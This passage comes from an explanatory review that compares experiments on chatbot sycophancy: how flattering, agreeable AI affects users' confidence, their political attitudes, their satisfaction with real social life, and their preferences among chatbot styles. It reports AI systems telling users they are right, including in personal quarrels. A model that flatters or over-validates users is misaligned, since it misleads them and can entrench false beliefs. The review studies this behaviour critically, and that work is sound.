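| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Critical replies | One reply or eight rounds | People were surer that they were right |
| Batista and Griffiths | A rule about numbers | Random examples | Three rounds | Fewer people found the rule, and confidence rose |
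| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Neutral AI, challenging AI or no AI | 12 conversations in three weeks | People were no more certain than with neutral AI, but more certain than with challenging AI |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Ordinary and objective AI | Up to seven rounds per topic | Opinions changed about equally often |

Differences in what the studies measured also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident that they had made the best decision, but this was not necessarily bad, since their accuracy also improved where there was a correct answer. They did not become detectably more confident that the side they had first favoured was right. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they had been in a conflict, which is closer to what we might expect sycophancy to distort.

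In a personal conflict, the chatbot also usually has only one side's account, so it can't establish what a user's sister meant by a remark. A careful user should therefore give its verdict on the quarrel less weight than its explanation of how tax brackets work. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence in moral tasks as in other tasks, and in subjective tasks as in objective ones. Their moral tasks mostly concerned strangers and small sums of money, so people may have had less to defend than in a quarrel of their own.

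None of these experiments tests what happens when someone discusses the same belief with a chatbot for a hundred rounds. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,364 participants, comes closest. The sycophantic AI did not make people steadily more certain. But it kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants chose from 16 topics, so a false belief had little chance to grow from one session to the next. Participants who used the sycophantic AI did feel increasingly understood by it. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

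The studies agree more on what users like. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the objective version lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three, but did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones. Users seem to want some agreement, but many do not want more than ordinary chatbots give.

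Noticing sycophancy need not lead users to object to it, discount it or switch to another assistant. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 10% of online discussions expressed positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour, and only about 1% described a loss of trust. Some users compared its validation to therapists' techniques.

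The results on politics are hard to explain. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no such effect in those experiments, which fits their view that only unexpected sycophancy misleads people. But their own highly sycophantic chatbot did not move people's opinions further apart, and Naveed and Fain's did not change opinions more often than the ordinary version. Political identity might explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's result was different. But Naveed and Fain's study also involved public policy, though its topics, such as a four-day working week, may have been less divisive.

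The largest gap in the evidence is that we don't know whether people who ask an ordinary chatbot about a personal conflict end up more convinced they are right than if they had asked nobody. Cheng and colleagues did not compare sycophantic AI with no advice, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not report whether sycophantic AI made people feel more in the right than neutral AI did.
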